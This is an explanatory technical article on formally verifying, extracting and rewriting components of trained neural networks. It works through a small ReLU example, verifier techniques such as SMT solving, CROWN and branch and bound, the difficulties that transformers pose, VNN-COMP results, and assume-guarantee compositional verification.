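# Proving, extracting and rewriting components of trained neural networks

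## Components, specifications and proofs

A trained neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and fixed arithmetic that combines them with an input to produce an output. A training program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. No person chooses the weights, so there is no source code that shows how the network tells one case from another. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) report the common view of networks as "programs that emerge from data via training".

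Some researchers now try to treat parts of trained neural networks the way engineers treat ordinary code. Most come from program verification or from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They take one component, such as a layer or a small group of neurons, and prove that it has a stated property. Or they write a readable program or an automaton (a list of states with rules for moving between them) to do the component's job, then try to prove that it does. The proofs cover only inputs declared in advance.

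### Who wants such proofs

Part of the demand for specifications and proofs comes from certification. At their highest assurance levels, the railway software safety standard BS EN 50128 and the computer security certification scheme Common Criteria both require a formal specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the system must do. In *Formalizing Neural Networks*, Brucker and Stell (2025) argue that neural networks are difficult to certify because the existing methods rely on program code that people can read, analyse and test, and a trained network has none. They define feed-forward networks (those whose values pass from input to output without loops) in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and import the trained weights, so that a user can prove properties of the network without converting it into readable code.

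Interpretability researchers have a different reason. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on language models, Anthropic researchers set out to learn whether people can reverse engineer these models into programs that humans can understand. Much of the evidence in this field comes from switching off part of a model and observing what changes. According to *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the usual automated methods for finding circuits (subsets of a network's computation said to carry out one behaviour) rely on heuristics or approximations and provide no guarantees over a continuous range of inputs.

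Neel Somani, an independent researcher, makes a broader case in a forum post called "The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability". The post dates from January 2026 or shortly before, since The Signal's *Neel Somani* (2026), a promotional article from that month, calls it recent. Somani thinks the field has no agreed goal and proposes "debuggability", which means that an engineer can trace a failure to a specific mechanism, change that mechanism with predictable effects, and certify that the change preserves the wanted behaviour on a bounded domain. One such guarantee would be "This subcircuit cannot activate a forbidden feature on domain D." He does not ask for proofs about whole models. Others doubt that reverse engineering is the best use of effort. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from that ambition towards work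 it can judge by empirical feedback on proxy tasks.

### A network small enough to check by hand

ReLU networks are the easiest networks to reason about. A neuron in such a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). If the result before the ReLU is positive, the neuron is on and returns it unchanged. Otherwise the neuron is off and returns zero. A layer is a row of neurons that take the same inputs, and their outputs are the inputs to the next layer. A layer with inputs x computes ReLU(Wx + b), where W holds the weights and b the biases, though the last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. Once we know which neurons are on, the rest of the computation is multiplication by constants and addition.

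Here is a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

f(x1, x2) = 0.98 ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

Let both inputs range between −1 and 1. The last two terms always add up to x2. If x2 is positive, ReLU(x2) returns it and the other term is zero; if x2 is negative, ReLU(x2) is zero and −ReLU(−x2) returns x2. So f is x2 + 0.98 ReLU(x1 − x2). The larger of two numbers has almost the same formula: max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), which is to say, start from x2 and add whatever x1 has over it. The network nearly computes the maximum, and the shortfall is

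max(x1, x2) − f(x1, x2) = 0.02 ReLU(x1 − x2).

| Input (x1, x2) | f | Maximum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| (1, −1) | 0.96 | 1 | 0.04 |

At (1, −1) the hidden neurons return 2, 0 and 1, and the output is 0.98 × 2 + 0 − 1 = 0.96. This example is enough to illustrate the definitions below, but the network was not trained, and a real component would take more than two lines of algebra to interpret.

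### The parts of a transformer

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text. This vector is called the residual stream. Each part reads the stream, computes something, and adds its result back, so the final vector is the starting vector plus the contributions of all the parts.

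An attention head moves information from one position to another. Its query-key side determines how much each position contributes. One weight matrix maps the stream at the current position i to a query q_i, and another maps the stream at each position j that the head may draw on to a key k_j. The score for the pair is the dot product q_i · k_j. After a fixed rescaling, the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights a_ij that add up to 1. The head's value-output side determines what information it moves. A third matrix maps the stream at position j to a value v_j, the head computes the weighted average Σ_j a_ij v_j, and a fourth matrix writes the result into the stream at position i.

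An MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network with a hidden layer, works on one position at a time. It is much like the example above, except that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, uses a smooth function called GELU instead of ReLU. Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, rescales the stream before a part reads it. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. At the end, another matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token that could come next. Much of this way of breaking down a transformer comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* attributes to a team led by Chris Olah at Anthropic.

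Even a small language model has many of these parts. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) modifies a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 144 attention heads, 25 normalisations and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Some parts are harder to reason about than others. A ReLU layer becomes linear once its neurons' on-off pattern is known, but an attention score multiplies two quantities that both change with the input, and LayerNorm divides by a quantity that also changes with it.

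A component is any part of a network considered on its own, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or a circuit that runs through several of these. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* gives the example of models trained on Python code, which have to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the most interpretable models, a handful of neurons and attention heads appear to store the type of the opening mark and reproduce it at the end of the string.

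The rest of the model normally feeds numbers into such a circuit, so anyone who cuts the circuit out has to choose what replaces them. Fixing these outside activations (the values that the other parts compute on a given input) at chosen values is called patching. Somani sets the contributions of the connections he deletes to zero. The same circuit may behave differently with other replacements, so any claim about it should state which were used.

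### Claims about every input in a domain

A specification pairs a condition P on the input with a condition Q on the output. In the notation of Cordeiro and colleagues, for every x, if P(x) holds then Q(f(x)) holds. Their example comes from ACAS Xu, a benchmark built on a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The network reads five measurements, such as the distance to an intruding aircraft, and returns one of five advisories. One of the benchmark's properties is that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. For the small network f, one possible specification is that the output stays between −1 and 1 whenever both inputs do. This holds because f equals either x2 or the weighted average 0.98 x1 + 0.02 x2, which lies between x1 and x2.

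Testing gives weaker support than this. Suppose an engineer claims that f never falls short of the maximum by more than 0.039. The claim is false, but only where x1 − x2 exceeds 1.95, a triangle in one corner of the domain that takes up 1/3,200 of its area. A thousand random test points would all miss the triangle about 73% of the time, and the results would then look the same as for a claim of 0.04. The 0.04 claim is true, because x1 − x2 cannot exceed 2 on this domain, so the shortfall cannot exceed 0.02 × 2. This algebra covers every input in the domain, while no number of random tests is guaranteed to tell the two claims apart.

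Somani had the same problem with a program meant to describe a quote-closing circuit. The program matched the circuit on every example in the dataset. A solver then searched a larger, bounded set of abstract inputs and found a short sequence, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the circuit output a single quote and the program output a double one. The program's answer looks like the sensible one, but it is still an error because the program was meant to describe the circuit, including its oddities.

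An input in the domain that violates the claim is a counterexample. A single counterexample disproves the claim, and anyone can check it by running the two functions. If the domain is finite, running both functions on every input can also prove the claim. Somani's smallest tasks have 128 possible inputs each, and he notes that brute force is enough to establish agreement on them. Testing every input is impossible on a continuous domain because it contains infinitely many points.

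A verifier is a program that takes a component and a specification and either proves that the component meets the specification, returns a counterexample, or reports that it cannot decide. It is sound if it never proves a false claim, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound. In practice, designers often give up some completeness for speed or simplicity. In one of Somani's experiments, the verifier checked whether slight disturbances to an internal vector could change a small transformer's choice, and it returned "unknown" on both of the model's tasks. For 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, the disturbances could cross a boundary between two branches of the normalisation step, and the proof method could not handle such crossings. The experiment found no disturbance that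 changed a choice. This kind of "unknown" reflects a limit of the method and is not evidence for or against the claim.

### Three ways for two functions to match

Claiming that a readable program matches a component requires a definition of matching. The formal definitions developed partly through work on compression, where engineers shrink a network to save memory or time and want assurance that the smaller version still behaves like the original. *CEG4N* (2022), for instance, deals with quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits.

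Exact equivalence is the strictest standard and requires the two functions to give identical outputs on every input in the domain. The function f is not exactly equivalent to the maximum, because (1, −1) is a counterexample.

Equivalence within a tolerance allows the outputs to differ by at most a stated amount, again on every input in the domain. The network f matches the maximum within 0.04. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) has the same idea under the name ε-equivalence, credits it to earlier work by Kleine Büning and colleagues, and recommends it for regression, where the output is a quantity and its size matters. (The inequality there is strict, so f would need a tolerance slightly above 0.04.)

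A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and picks the highest. Two classifiers have same-decision equivalence if they pick the same answer on every input in the domain, even if their scores differ. Both compression papers call this top-1 equivalence. Somani narrows it to a short list of candidate answers. For quote closing, the list contains only the single and double quotes, so a proof of this kind would not rule out a third token scoring higher than both.

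Same-decision equivalence and closeness in value are different properties, and neither implies the other. Suppose that a later part of a system uses only the sign of f. At (0.01, −1) the maximum is 0.01 and f returns −0.0102, so the values differ by about 0.02, well within tolerance, but the decisions are opposite. A function that returned ten times the maximum would always have the right sign but could be off by 9. Closeness does guarantee the same decision when the score is further from the threshold than the tolerance, so here the sign is safe whenever the maximum is more than 0.04 from zero.

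### From a component to its replacement

In the full procedure, a researcher isolates a component and declares its domain, extracts a readable version, proves that the two match on that domain, and then either replaces the component with the readable version or uses that version to guide edits to the original. Few projects complete every step. Brucker and Stell prove properties of a network without rewriting it, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* is about proving that an isolated circuit agrees with the model it came from. Somani completes the procedure for one circuit, including replacement, in a model that he altered beforehand to make the proof possible.

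For f, the isolated component is the network itself, the domain is the square from −1 to 1, and the readable program is max(x1, x2). An attempt to prove exact equivalence fails at (1, −1). The researcher can keep the program and weaken the claim to a tolerance of 0.04, or restrict the domain to inputs where x1 is no larger than x2, on which the match is exact. The researcher can also change the program to x2 + 0.98 max(x1 − x2, 0), which matches everywhere but is harder to read and no longer has a familiar name. On a real component each option has a drawback, and which one is acceptable depends on what the rest of the model does with the output. If the next layer multiplies it by 100, a shortfall of 0.04 becomes 4.

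## How a verifier proves a property of a small network

A few lines of algebra showed that the small network

f(x1, x2) = 0.98 ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. That argument started from the observation that the last two terms add up to x2. Trained components rarely offer such a shortcut, so a verifier needs a procedure that reaches the same result from the weights alone.

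### Searching for a counterexample

To prove that f ≤ 1, a verifier searches for an input that breaks the claim. The query is a list of constraints:

−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,  −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1,  y = f(x1, x2),  y > 1

If some values satisfy all the constraints, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and those values are a counterexample. If no values do, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds on the whole domain. The terms come from logic solvers and are easy to mix up, because UNSAT is the result an engineer hopes for. The query needs the strict inequality y > 1 because f equals 1 at (1, 1), so y ≥ 1 would make the query SAT even though the property is true.

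*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes local robustness as the most widely studied property. A classifier is locally robust around an input it classifies correctly if it assigns the same class to every input within a small distance ε. For images, this usually means that each pixel may change by at most ε.

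Many verifiers read queries in a shared format, VNN-LIB, and load the network from a separate file. In version 1.0, a query can refer only to the input and output of a single network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) extends the format to queries about several networks, which is useful for comparing two of them. It also allows queries to refer to values in hidden layers, so an engineer can state a property of a component in the middle of a network without first saving that component as its own network.

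### Exact encodings of the ReLU

Everything in the query is linear except the ReLUs. Write z for a neuron's value before the ReLU and h for its value after. Then h = ReLU(z) means

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0).

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver handles formulas that mix "and" and "or" with arithmetic. It picks one side of each "or" and checks whether the remaining linear constraints have a solution. Three hidden neurons give eight combinations, but a good solver can skip some. Suppose it assumes that ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2) are both on. Then x2 must be 0 and f is at most 0.98, so there is no counterexample, whether the third neuron is on or off. The solver can record that this pair of choices fails and never try it again. NeuralSAT, one of the leading verifiers, relies on this technique, which comes from solvers for pure logic.

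The best-known early solver of this type is Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by letting some ReLU equations be violated temporarily. The solver repairs them one at a time and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when the repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues used it to check properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) write in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished.

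Mixed-integer programming encodes the same choice as a number. Each neuron gets an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1. For the neuron ReLU(x1 − x2), whose z lies between −2 and 2, the constraints are

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ 2a,  h ≤ z + 2(1 − a).

If a is 1, the second and fourth constraints force h = z. If a is 0, the first and third force h = 0. The solver then maximises y and finds a maximum of 1, which proves the property.

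The constants in these constraints are bounds on z that must be known before the solver starts. Tighter bounds help because mixed-integer solvers usually begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. This allows h to be as large as 0.5z + 1, and wider bounds on z could allow even larger values, leaving the solver more to rule out. So even the exact encodings depend on a fast way to bound the values inside a network.

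### Bounds from intervals and from straight lines

Interval bound propagation is the verification method that needs the least computation. It computes lower and upper limits for the values in the network, one layer at a time. To get the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight.

| Neuron | Range before the ReLU | Range after the ReLU | Weight in f |
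|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0.98 |
| ReLU(x2) | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(−x2) | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 |

So f ≤ 0.98 × 2 + 1 − 0 = 2.96, which is true but too loose to prove f ≤ 1. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the neurons as independent. Reaching 2.96 would require x2 = −1 to make x1 − x2 equal 2, and also x2 = 1 to make ReLU(x2) equal 1.

The method called CROWN keeps track of the connection. Instead of two numbers, it bounds each neuron by two straight lines. If z lies between a negative lower limit l and a positive upper limit u, then

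λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where the slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin. An upper bound on f needs the upper line for the two neurons with positive weights and the lower line for the one with a negative weight:

ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1

ReLU(x2) ≤ 0.5x2 + 0.5

−ReLU(−x2) ≤ λx2

Substituting these into f gives

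f ≤ 0.98[0.5(x1 − x2) + 1] + 0.5x2 + 0.5 + λx2 = 0.49x1 + (0.01 + λ)x2 + 1.48.

The right-hand side is largest at x1 = x2 = 1, where it equals 1.98 + λ. The best choice is therefore λ = 0, which gives a bound of 1.98. Most of the gain over intervals comes from the terms −0.49x2 and 0.5x2, which almost cancel once both are written in terms of the same input. The slope matters too, because λ = 1 would give 2.98, slightly worse than the interval bound.

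In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each layer with its lines until only the inputs are left. A refinement called α-CROWN treats each neuron's slope as an adjustable number, α, and tunes these numbers by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

Both methods are sound, apart from rounding errors and bugs, but incomplete. A bound of 1.98 neither proves that f stays below 1 nor provides a counterexample, so a verifier that stopped here would have to report "unknown".

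### Branch and bound

The bound of 1.98 is loose because some neurons could be either on or off. Once the sign of z is fixed, the ReLU is a straight line and needs no approximation. If the bound is too weak, branch and bound therefore splits the problem into two cases according to the sign of one neuron's z and bounds each case separately.

Take the sign of x1 − x2 first. If x1 ≤ x2, then ReLU(x1 − x2) is 0 and

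f ≤ 0.5x2 + 0.5 + λx2.

With λ = 0 this is at most 1.00, which settles the case. If x1 ≥ x2, the same neuron returns x1 − x2 exactly, and

f ≤ 0.98(x1 − x2) + 0.5x2 + 0.5 + λx2 = 0.98x1 + (λ − 0.48)x2 + 0.5.

Here λ = 0 is no longer the best slope. It would give 1.96, at (1, −1). Setting λ = 0.48 removes x2 from the expression and brings the bound down to 0.98 + 0.5 = 1.48. That is still too high, so this case needs another split, on the sign of x2. The new split settles both remaining neurons at once, because one of them is on exactly when the other is off. Whichever sign x2 has, the last two terms of f now equal x2 and

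f = 0.98(x1 − x2) + x2 = 0.98x1 + 0.02x2.

If x2 ≥ 0, the largest value is 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.00. If x2 ≤ 0, it is 0.98.

| Case | Upper bound on f | Largest value | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.49x1 + 0.01x2 + 1.48 | 1.98 | Splits |
| x1 ≤ x2 | 0.5x2 + 0.5 | 1.00 | Closes the case |
| x1 ≥ x2 | 0.98x1 + 0.5 | 1.48 | Splits again |
| x1 ≥ x2 and x2 ≥ 0 | 0.98x1 + 0.02x2 | 1.00 | Closes the case |
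| x1 ≥ x2 and x2 ≤ 0 | 0.98x1 + 0.02x2 | 0.98 | Closes the case |

The three closed cases cover the whole square, so f ≤ 1 everywhere on it. The proof needed only three cases, although the three neurons have eight on-off patterns. If the claim had been f ≤ 0.99, the case with x1 ≥ x2 and x2 ≥ 0 would have stayed open. Since f is exactly linear there, the point where it is largest, (1, 1), would have been a counterexample. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because, after enough splits, no approximation is left and every case either closes or produces a counterexample.

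The condition x1 ≤ x2 cuts the square along a diagonal, but the bounds above are maxima over the full square, including points outside the case. They were tight enough to prove f ≤ 1, but they are too loose to prove that f never falls more than 0.04 below x1. Once the signs are fixed with x1 ≤ x2, f equals x2, so the verifier has to bound x1 − x2. This difference is never positive inside the case, but it can reach 2 over the full square. To tighten the bound, the verifier adds β(x2 − x1) for some β ≥ 0. This term is never negative inside the case, so the maximum of the sum is still a valid upper bound there, and with β = 1 the sum is 0 everywhere.

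The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all these techniques. It first tries to prove the property with tuned slopes and starts splitting if that fails. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, it adjusts the α and β values together by gradient methods and uses large matrix multiplications on a graphics processor (GPU) to bound thousands of cases in parallel. For smaller networks, it can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver. It won the verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools now seem to be converging on the same design.

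### What NP-completeness rules out

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into network queries. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause.

To translate the formula into a network, let inputs a, b and c stand for the three variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause fails only if a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) returns 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Adding up one such neuron per clause gives an output that is 0 only if every clause holds. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output to exclude them. This output adds up a − ReLU(2a − 1) and the same expression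 for b and c. Each term is 0 when its input is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If a verifier finds an input that makes both outputs 0, that input satisfies the formula.

No known algorithm therefore answers all such queries in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. But the theorem concerns the worst case as networks grow, so we can infer little from it about any particular small component. If k neurons can be either on or off over the domain, a verifier can settle the question by solving at most 2^k linear problems. For 20 such neurons, that is about a million problems, which is manageable. Neurons that stay on or stay off over the whole domain don't add to the count, so narrowing the domain often makes the proof easier.

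Even for larger networks, the worst case is a poor predictor of running time. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and so up to 2^300 patterns, but in the 2025 competition three verifiers decided all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds each. The competition also included 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks much like the sketch above. Three tools solved all of them. Another tool, PyRAT, found all 50 counterexamples but completed only 9 of the 50 proofs. That gap is typical of NP-complete problems, because a single lucky guess can establish that a counterexample exists, while a proof has to cover every case.

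Size is also an unreliable guide to difficulty. Li and Nguyen's Relusplitter, another of the competition's benchmarks, takes a network and a property and produces an equivalent network on which the same property is harder to prove, by replacing neurons whose sign was fixed with neurons whose sign varies. Two components that compute the same function can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, which is one reason to care about how a component is written as well as what it computes. α,β-CROWN decided 78% of the queries in the Relusplitter benchmark.

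### Why transformers are harder

Splitting a ReLU once removes its approximation error completely. This isn't true of the operations that distinguish a transformer from a plain ReLU network.

In an attention score, for example, suppose that one entry q of a query and one entry k of a key each range from −1 to 1. The tightest linear upper bounds on their product are q − k + 1 and k − q + 1. At q = k = 0 both bounds give 1, but the product is 0. Splitting both ranges at zero produces four cases and reduces the largest gap between bound and product from 1 to 0.25. Halving the ranges again produces sixteen cases and a gap of 0.0625. Further splitting never reduces the gap to zero. A head in the smallest GPT-2 adds up 64 such products for every pair of positions it compares.

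A verifier can also easily lose the fact that softmax weights add up to 1. Suppose two positions have scores between −1 and 1, so each weight is between about 0.12 and 0.88. If the value at both positions is 1, the weighted average is always exactly 1. But interval arithmetic bounds the two weights separately, so it can only show that the average is between about 0.24 and 1.76.

A verifier's bounds on layer normalisation can be very loose, because the operation divides by a standard deviation that may be close to zero. Suppose a stream has two entries, t and −t, where t lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is the size of t. Implementations add a small constant, commonly 0.00001, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so the first entry after normalisation is t/√(t² + 0.00001), which is always between −1 and 1. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator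 separately gets at most 0.1 for the numerator and at least about 0.0032 for the denominator. It therefore computes an upper bound of 31.6, and the next layer starts from a range more than thirty times too wide.

Verifiers have better relaxations than these simple ones, and α,β-CROWN can branch on other nonlinear functions as well as on the signs of ReLUs. Still, when its developers designed a transformer benchmark for the competition, they made it easier to verify by using few layers and heads and by replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation. After training, batch normalisation multiplies and shifts by fixed numbers, so it is linear and a verifier doesn't need to relax it. However, a model with batch normalisation, or with no normalisation at all, is no longer a standard transformer.

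### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition in which verifiers run on equally priced hardware with time limits. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The competition's website lists the 2026 round for 24 and 25 July in Lisbon. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 sets of queries. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of those sets, as published by Kaulen and colleagues.

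| Benchmark | Parameters | Task | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Classifying sentences | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Aircraft advisories | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | Classifying images with a transformer | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Classifying images | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
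| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Classifying images | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Classifying images | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

VGGNet16, the largest network in the table, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN decided every query on it. The queries also differ, so this result does not show that VGGNet16 is easier to verify in general. Its queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 colour values, and a single-pixel query leaves most of the network's neurons with a fixed sign. The transformer queries let all 3,072 input values vary by 1/255. The transformer benchmark also excludes images that a basic linear relaxation could verify and those for which its designers could find a counterexample, leaving 200 hard ones. In another benchmark, which includes transformers among its image generators, only five input numbers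 vary, and three tools decided all 21 queries.

The transformers have only two or three layers, with three attention heads per layer, while the smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads in total. The second-best tool proved 83 of the 200 queries on these transformers.

The safeNLP networks are closer to language models, but they only process a language model's output. The language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons uses that list to sort the sentence into one of two classes. One version identifies people asking whether they are talking to a robot. The queries cover only the small network. Each query tests whether the network correctly classifies every list of numbers in a box around several rewordings of a sentence. In 60% of the boxes, it misclassifies at least one list, but there may be no sentence that produces that list.

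Memory also limits CROWN, which has to hold the network's weights and the coefficients of its lines, usually on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to split this load across two GPUs with techniques that developers use to train large models. One approach, which divided both the weights and the coefficients, cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes on a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. In deeper networks, however, their implementation has to fall back on intervals for some layers. The lower bounds were still valid, but they moved by up to 5.6 on a four-layer network and by up to 792 on a six-layer one, and a bound that is off by 792 proves very little.

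The other approach divides only the weights and reassembles each layer just before use. The bounds stay identical to the last bit, and peak memory on wide networks falls by 34% to 39%. This saving disappears with branching, because most of the memory then goes to the adjustable slopes (the λ of the worked example), and every neuron needs its own slope in every open case. In a six-layer digit classifier, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes.

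They also ran the competition's two-layer transformer for ten rounds of branching. The run confirmed that the divided version computes the same bounds but did not prove or disprove a property. The only property they report proving on two GPUs concerns an image classifier from the CIFAR-100 benchmark. They also proved it on a single GPU, using slightly less memory.

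## The inputs a component can receive, and what its proof says about the whole model

Most of the competition's queries concern whole networks, and an engineer can describe the possible inputs in ordinary terms, such as pixel values within 1/255 of a photograph's or an intruding aircraft at a certain distance. A component in the middle of a network receives activations instead. Which activations can occur depends on the weights before the component and on every input users might give the model, and nobody has a list of them. Before proving anything about the component, an engineer therefore has to choose a domain, the set of activations the proof will cover.

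### Four domains for one component

Suppose that f, the small network from the earlier examples, sits inside a larger network. The larger network has one input t, between −1 and 1, and its earlier layers compute

x1 = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t)

x2 = 0.5 ReLU(t) + 0.5 ReLU(−t)

so x1 is the size of t and x2 is half of that. As before, f falls short of the larger of its inputs by 0.02 ReLU(x1 − x2). Here x1 − x2 never exceeds 0.5, so the shortfall never exceeds 0.01, which it reaches at t = 1 and t = −1. In a real model the engineer would not know this figure, and the bound would depend on the domain.

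| Domain for (x1, x2) | Values it contains | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | Three points, from t = 0.2, −0.3 and 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Box around the recordings | x1 from 0.2 to 0.4, x2 from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.006 |
| Over-approximation by intervals | x1 from 0 to 2, x2 from 0 to 1 | 0.04 |
| Whole space | Every pair of numbers | No limit |

Checking a component on recorded activations only requires running it, so the check works as easily for attention and layer normalisation as for ReLUs. But the result covers only those recordings. In this case it misses t = 1, where the shortfall is two and a half times larger. The check is a proof about the model only if the recordings cover every possible input, as they could in Somani's smallest tasks.

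The box lets each activation vary independently between its lowest and highest recorded value, so it covers infinitely many points that nobody recorded. Its worst point, (0.4, 0.1), never occurs because x1 is always twice x2, so a verifier could return a counterexample that no input to the model can produce. The box also leaves out (1, 0.5), which occurs when t = 1.

The over-approximation contains everything the earlier layers can produce, so the bound of 0.04 holds for every t, though it is four times too high. A better bounding method that still uses boxes could lower the bound only to 0.02. The smallest box that contains every reachable pair runs from 0 to 1 for x1 and from 0 to 0.5 for x2, and the shortfall can reach 0.02 on that box. To prove 0.01, the engineer needs a domain that also encodes how x1 and x2 are related.

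A proof over the whole space would still hold after any change to the earlier layers, including retraining. Few error tolerances hold over the whole space, because the difference between two linear functions with slightly different slopes grows without limit. An exact match can hold, and x2 + 0.98 max(x1 − x2, 0) does equal f everywhere. Layer normalisation also shrinks the domain a proof must cover. In the smallest GPT-2, a component that reads the residual stream through LayerNorm receives 768 numbers. Before the learned scale and shift, these have mean 0 and standard deviation at most 1, so the length of the vector at that point cannot exceed √768, or about 27.7. If the researcher patches activations outside a circuit over a continuous range, a proof about the circuit needs a second domain for those activations.

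### Passing a guarantee from one part to the next

A claim about the whole model requires a domain that contains everything the component can receive. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which software engineers have used since the 1980s, turns this requirement into a proof rule. Write ⟨A, N, G⟩ for the claim that whenever the input of N satisfies A, its output satisfies G. If N1 feeds into N2, then

⟨A, N1, I⟩ and ⟨I, N2, G⟩ together imply ⟨A, N2 after N1, G⟩.

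In the example, A limits t to between −1 and 1, I is the interval box, and G is a shortfall of at most 0.04. N1 maps every permitted t to a point in I, and every point in I satisfies G, so every permitted t satisfies G. The same argument works for any number of parts in a row. Choosing I is the hard step. If I is too small, some of N1's outputs can fall outside it, which makes the first claim false. If I is too large, the second claim may fail at points N1 never produces.

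*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, an anonymous 2025 NeurIPS submission, introduces CoVeNN, a tool that automates this choice. CoVeNN cuts a network into consecutive parts and uses an existing verifier to compute coarse bounds on each part's output. If these bounds are enough to show that the last part meets the specification, the proof is complete. Otherwise, CoVeNN tightens them. It uses gradient methods to search for each part's lowest and highest outputs, which gives bounds that are probably slightly too tight. It then picks bounds between these and the coarse ones, and uses the verifier to try to prove that the part's outputs stay within them.

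A failed attempt is still useful, because the verifier returns the limits it could prove. In the submission's illustration, one neuron has a coarse range of −5 to 5 and a sampled range of −2 to 2. The verifier cannot prove −3 to 3, but the bounds it returns support −4 to 4, which is tight enough to prove the property. CoVeNN relies only on boxes that the verifier has proved, so its results are sound if the verifier is.

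The experiments used seven image networks with 20 robustness properties each. Four of the networks were classifiers, and three were autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it.

| Method | Properties proved, out of 140 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN alone | 11 |
| NeuralSAT alone | 14 |
| CoVeNN using NeuralSAT, without tightening | 45 |
| CoVeNN using α,β-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN using NeuralSAT | 95 |

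Much of the gain comes from using less memory. On a GPU with 24 gigabytes, both verifiers ran out of memory or time on five of the seven networks when they worked alone. On the smallest classifier, which CoVeNN did not split, CoVeNN and NeuralSAT each proved 11 properties. The researchers looked for networks that existing tools could not handle, so the nearly sevenfold improvement is specific to such networks. Forty-two of the properties were not settled by any method.

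The largest of the seven networks has 110 layers and 706,000 parameters. CoVeNN split it into three parts and proved 13 of its 20 properties. None of the seven is a transformer, and even the smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters. A transformer is in principle easy to split, since everything passed between layers goes through the residual stream, but the verifier would still have to bound the attention and normalisation inside each part.

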